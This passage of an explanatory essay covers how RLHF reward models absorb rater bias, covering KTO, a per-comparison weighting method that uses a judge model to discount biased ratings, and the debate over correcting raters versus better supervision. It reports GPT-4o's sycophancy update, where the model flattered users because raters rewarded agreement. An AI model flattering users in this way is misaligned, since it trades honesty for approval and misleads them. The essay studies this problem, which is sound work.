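The connection to real people's psychology is also loose. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power of 0.88 with a smoother curve because the original made training unstable. They replaced the factor of 2.25 with separate weights for good and bad answers, which an engineer sets. They left out the part of prospect theory about misjudged probabilities, since people never see the full range of answers a language model might give. They don't claim that a simple formula captures human behavior. KTO's success is therefore evidence that its training objective is useful, but only weak evidence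 about how people judge text.

### A separate noise level for each comparison

Horter and colleagues come closer to the original aim, because they try to recover what raters would prefer without their biases. They keep the softmax rule but give each comparison its own α. Another language model estimates the probability D that the answer the rater chose reflects a cognitive bias, and then

α = 1/(1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

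where θ is the level of suspicion at which α falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. A comparison that looks biased therefore has little influence on the reward model.

With a single α for all comparisons, no positive value could turn the fitted gap of −0.41 into a positive one. Separate values can. Suppose three raters choose the biased answer for every one who chooses the correct answer. The reward model ranks the correct answer first if

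α for the correct choices > 3 × α for the biased choices

Values of 0.9 and 0.1 satisfy this easily. The minority outweighs the majority because the judge trusts it more.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions that psychologists and computer scientists had designed to provoke known biases, such as anchoring on the first piece of information. Their simulated raters preferred the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger of two test sets, a language model answered correctly 42% of the time before training, less than 2% of the time after training with a fixed α, and 68% of the time after training with separate values of α.

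Much of the improvement came from the judge. Every pair contained one correct and one biased answer, so identifying the biased answer also identified the correct one. Compared with a fixed α, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the judge recognized more than 85% of the time, but hardly changed for the four that it recognized less than 55% of the time. Horter and colleagues had also used 20 labeled examples of each bias to correct for types on which the judge tended to pick the wrong answer. The study does not show how the method would do on comparisons with no agreed correct answer, which are common in practice.

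### Modeling raters or helping them judge

Horter and colleagues conclude that progress may depend less on ideal feedback than on modeling how feedback goes wrong. Others have begun to look for the distortions directly. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), for example, proposes a framework for auditing whether raters' state affects their answers. The argument for this work is that a shared bias doesn't average out, however many raters a company hires, and that the Bradley–Terry formula has no term for it.

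In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, by contrast, the reward model works as intended and favors agreement because the raters do. They see this as support for relying less on human ratings and more on explicit rules or supervision by other AI models. OpenAI also responded to the GPT-4o update by changing its supervision. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised new training techniques, new instructions to the model and more safeguards for honesty. In the later account, it added tests for flattery, more weight for expert testers' impressions, and a policy of blocking releases over behavior problems even when users seem satisfied. None of these measures involves an explicit model of the people who press the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

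Better supervision has an important advantage over correction after the fact, because a rater who sees the full log can change their own mind, and nobody has to claim to know what the rater really wanted. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that their method risks paternalism, since it lets a language model overrule what people explicitly chose. They defend it by arguing that it intervenes only where long-established experiments have shown that people judge badly.

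But supervision doesn't remove the need to understand human error. People write the rules, and language models that act as judges have learned from human text. Horter and colleagues cite several studies in which language models picked up cognitive biases during training. Someone also has to decide which errors to test for. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems before the update, but the company added sycophancy to its release tests only after the failure. People test for flattery because they expect users to reward it, and that expectation is a model of bias even if nobody has written it as a formula. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) explicitly combines the two approaches by making the evaluator's beliefs part of the method.

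Whether anyone should correct a rating also depends on what the rating is for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgment, provide evidence about some fact, or have authority of their own as representatives of the public. A company can reasonably discard a rating that misapplies its instructions, and it can correct for bias in ratings it uses as evidence. But when raters have authority as representatives of the public, adjusting their ratings is more like changing their votes.

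The thumbs buttons don't separate these roles. A thumbs-up for a false medical claim is poor evidence about medicine, so a designer has good reason to correct for it. But a thumbs-up for a warm tone may just express how that person wants to be spoken to. A correction that reduced the influence of both would address the medical error but also override a preference that wasn't mistaken.
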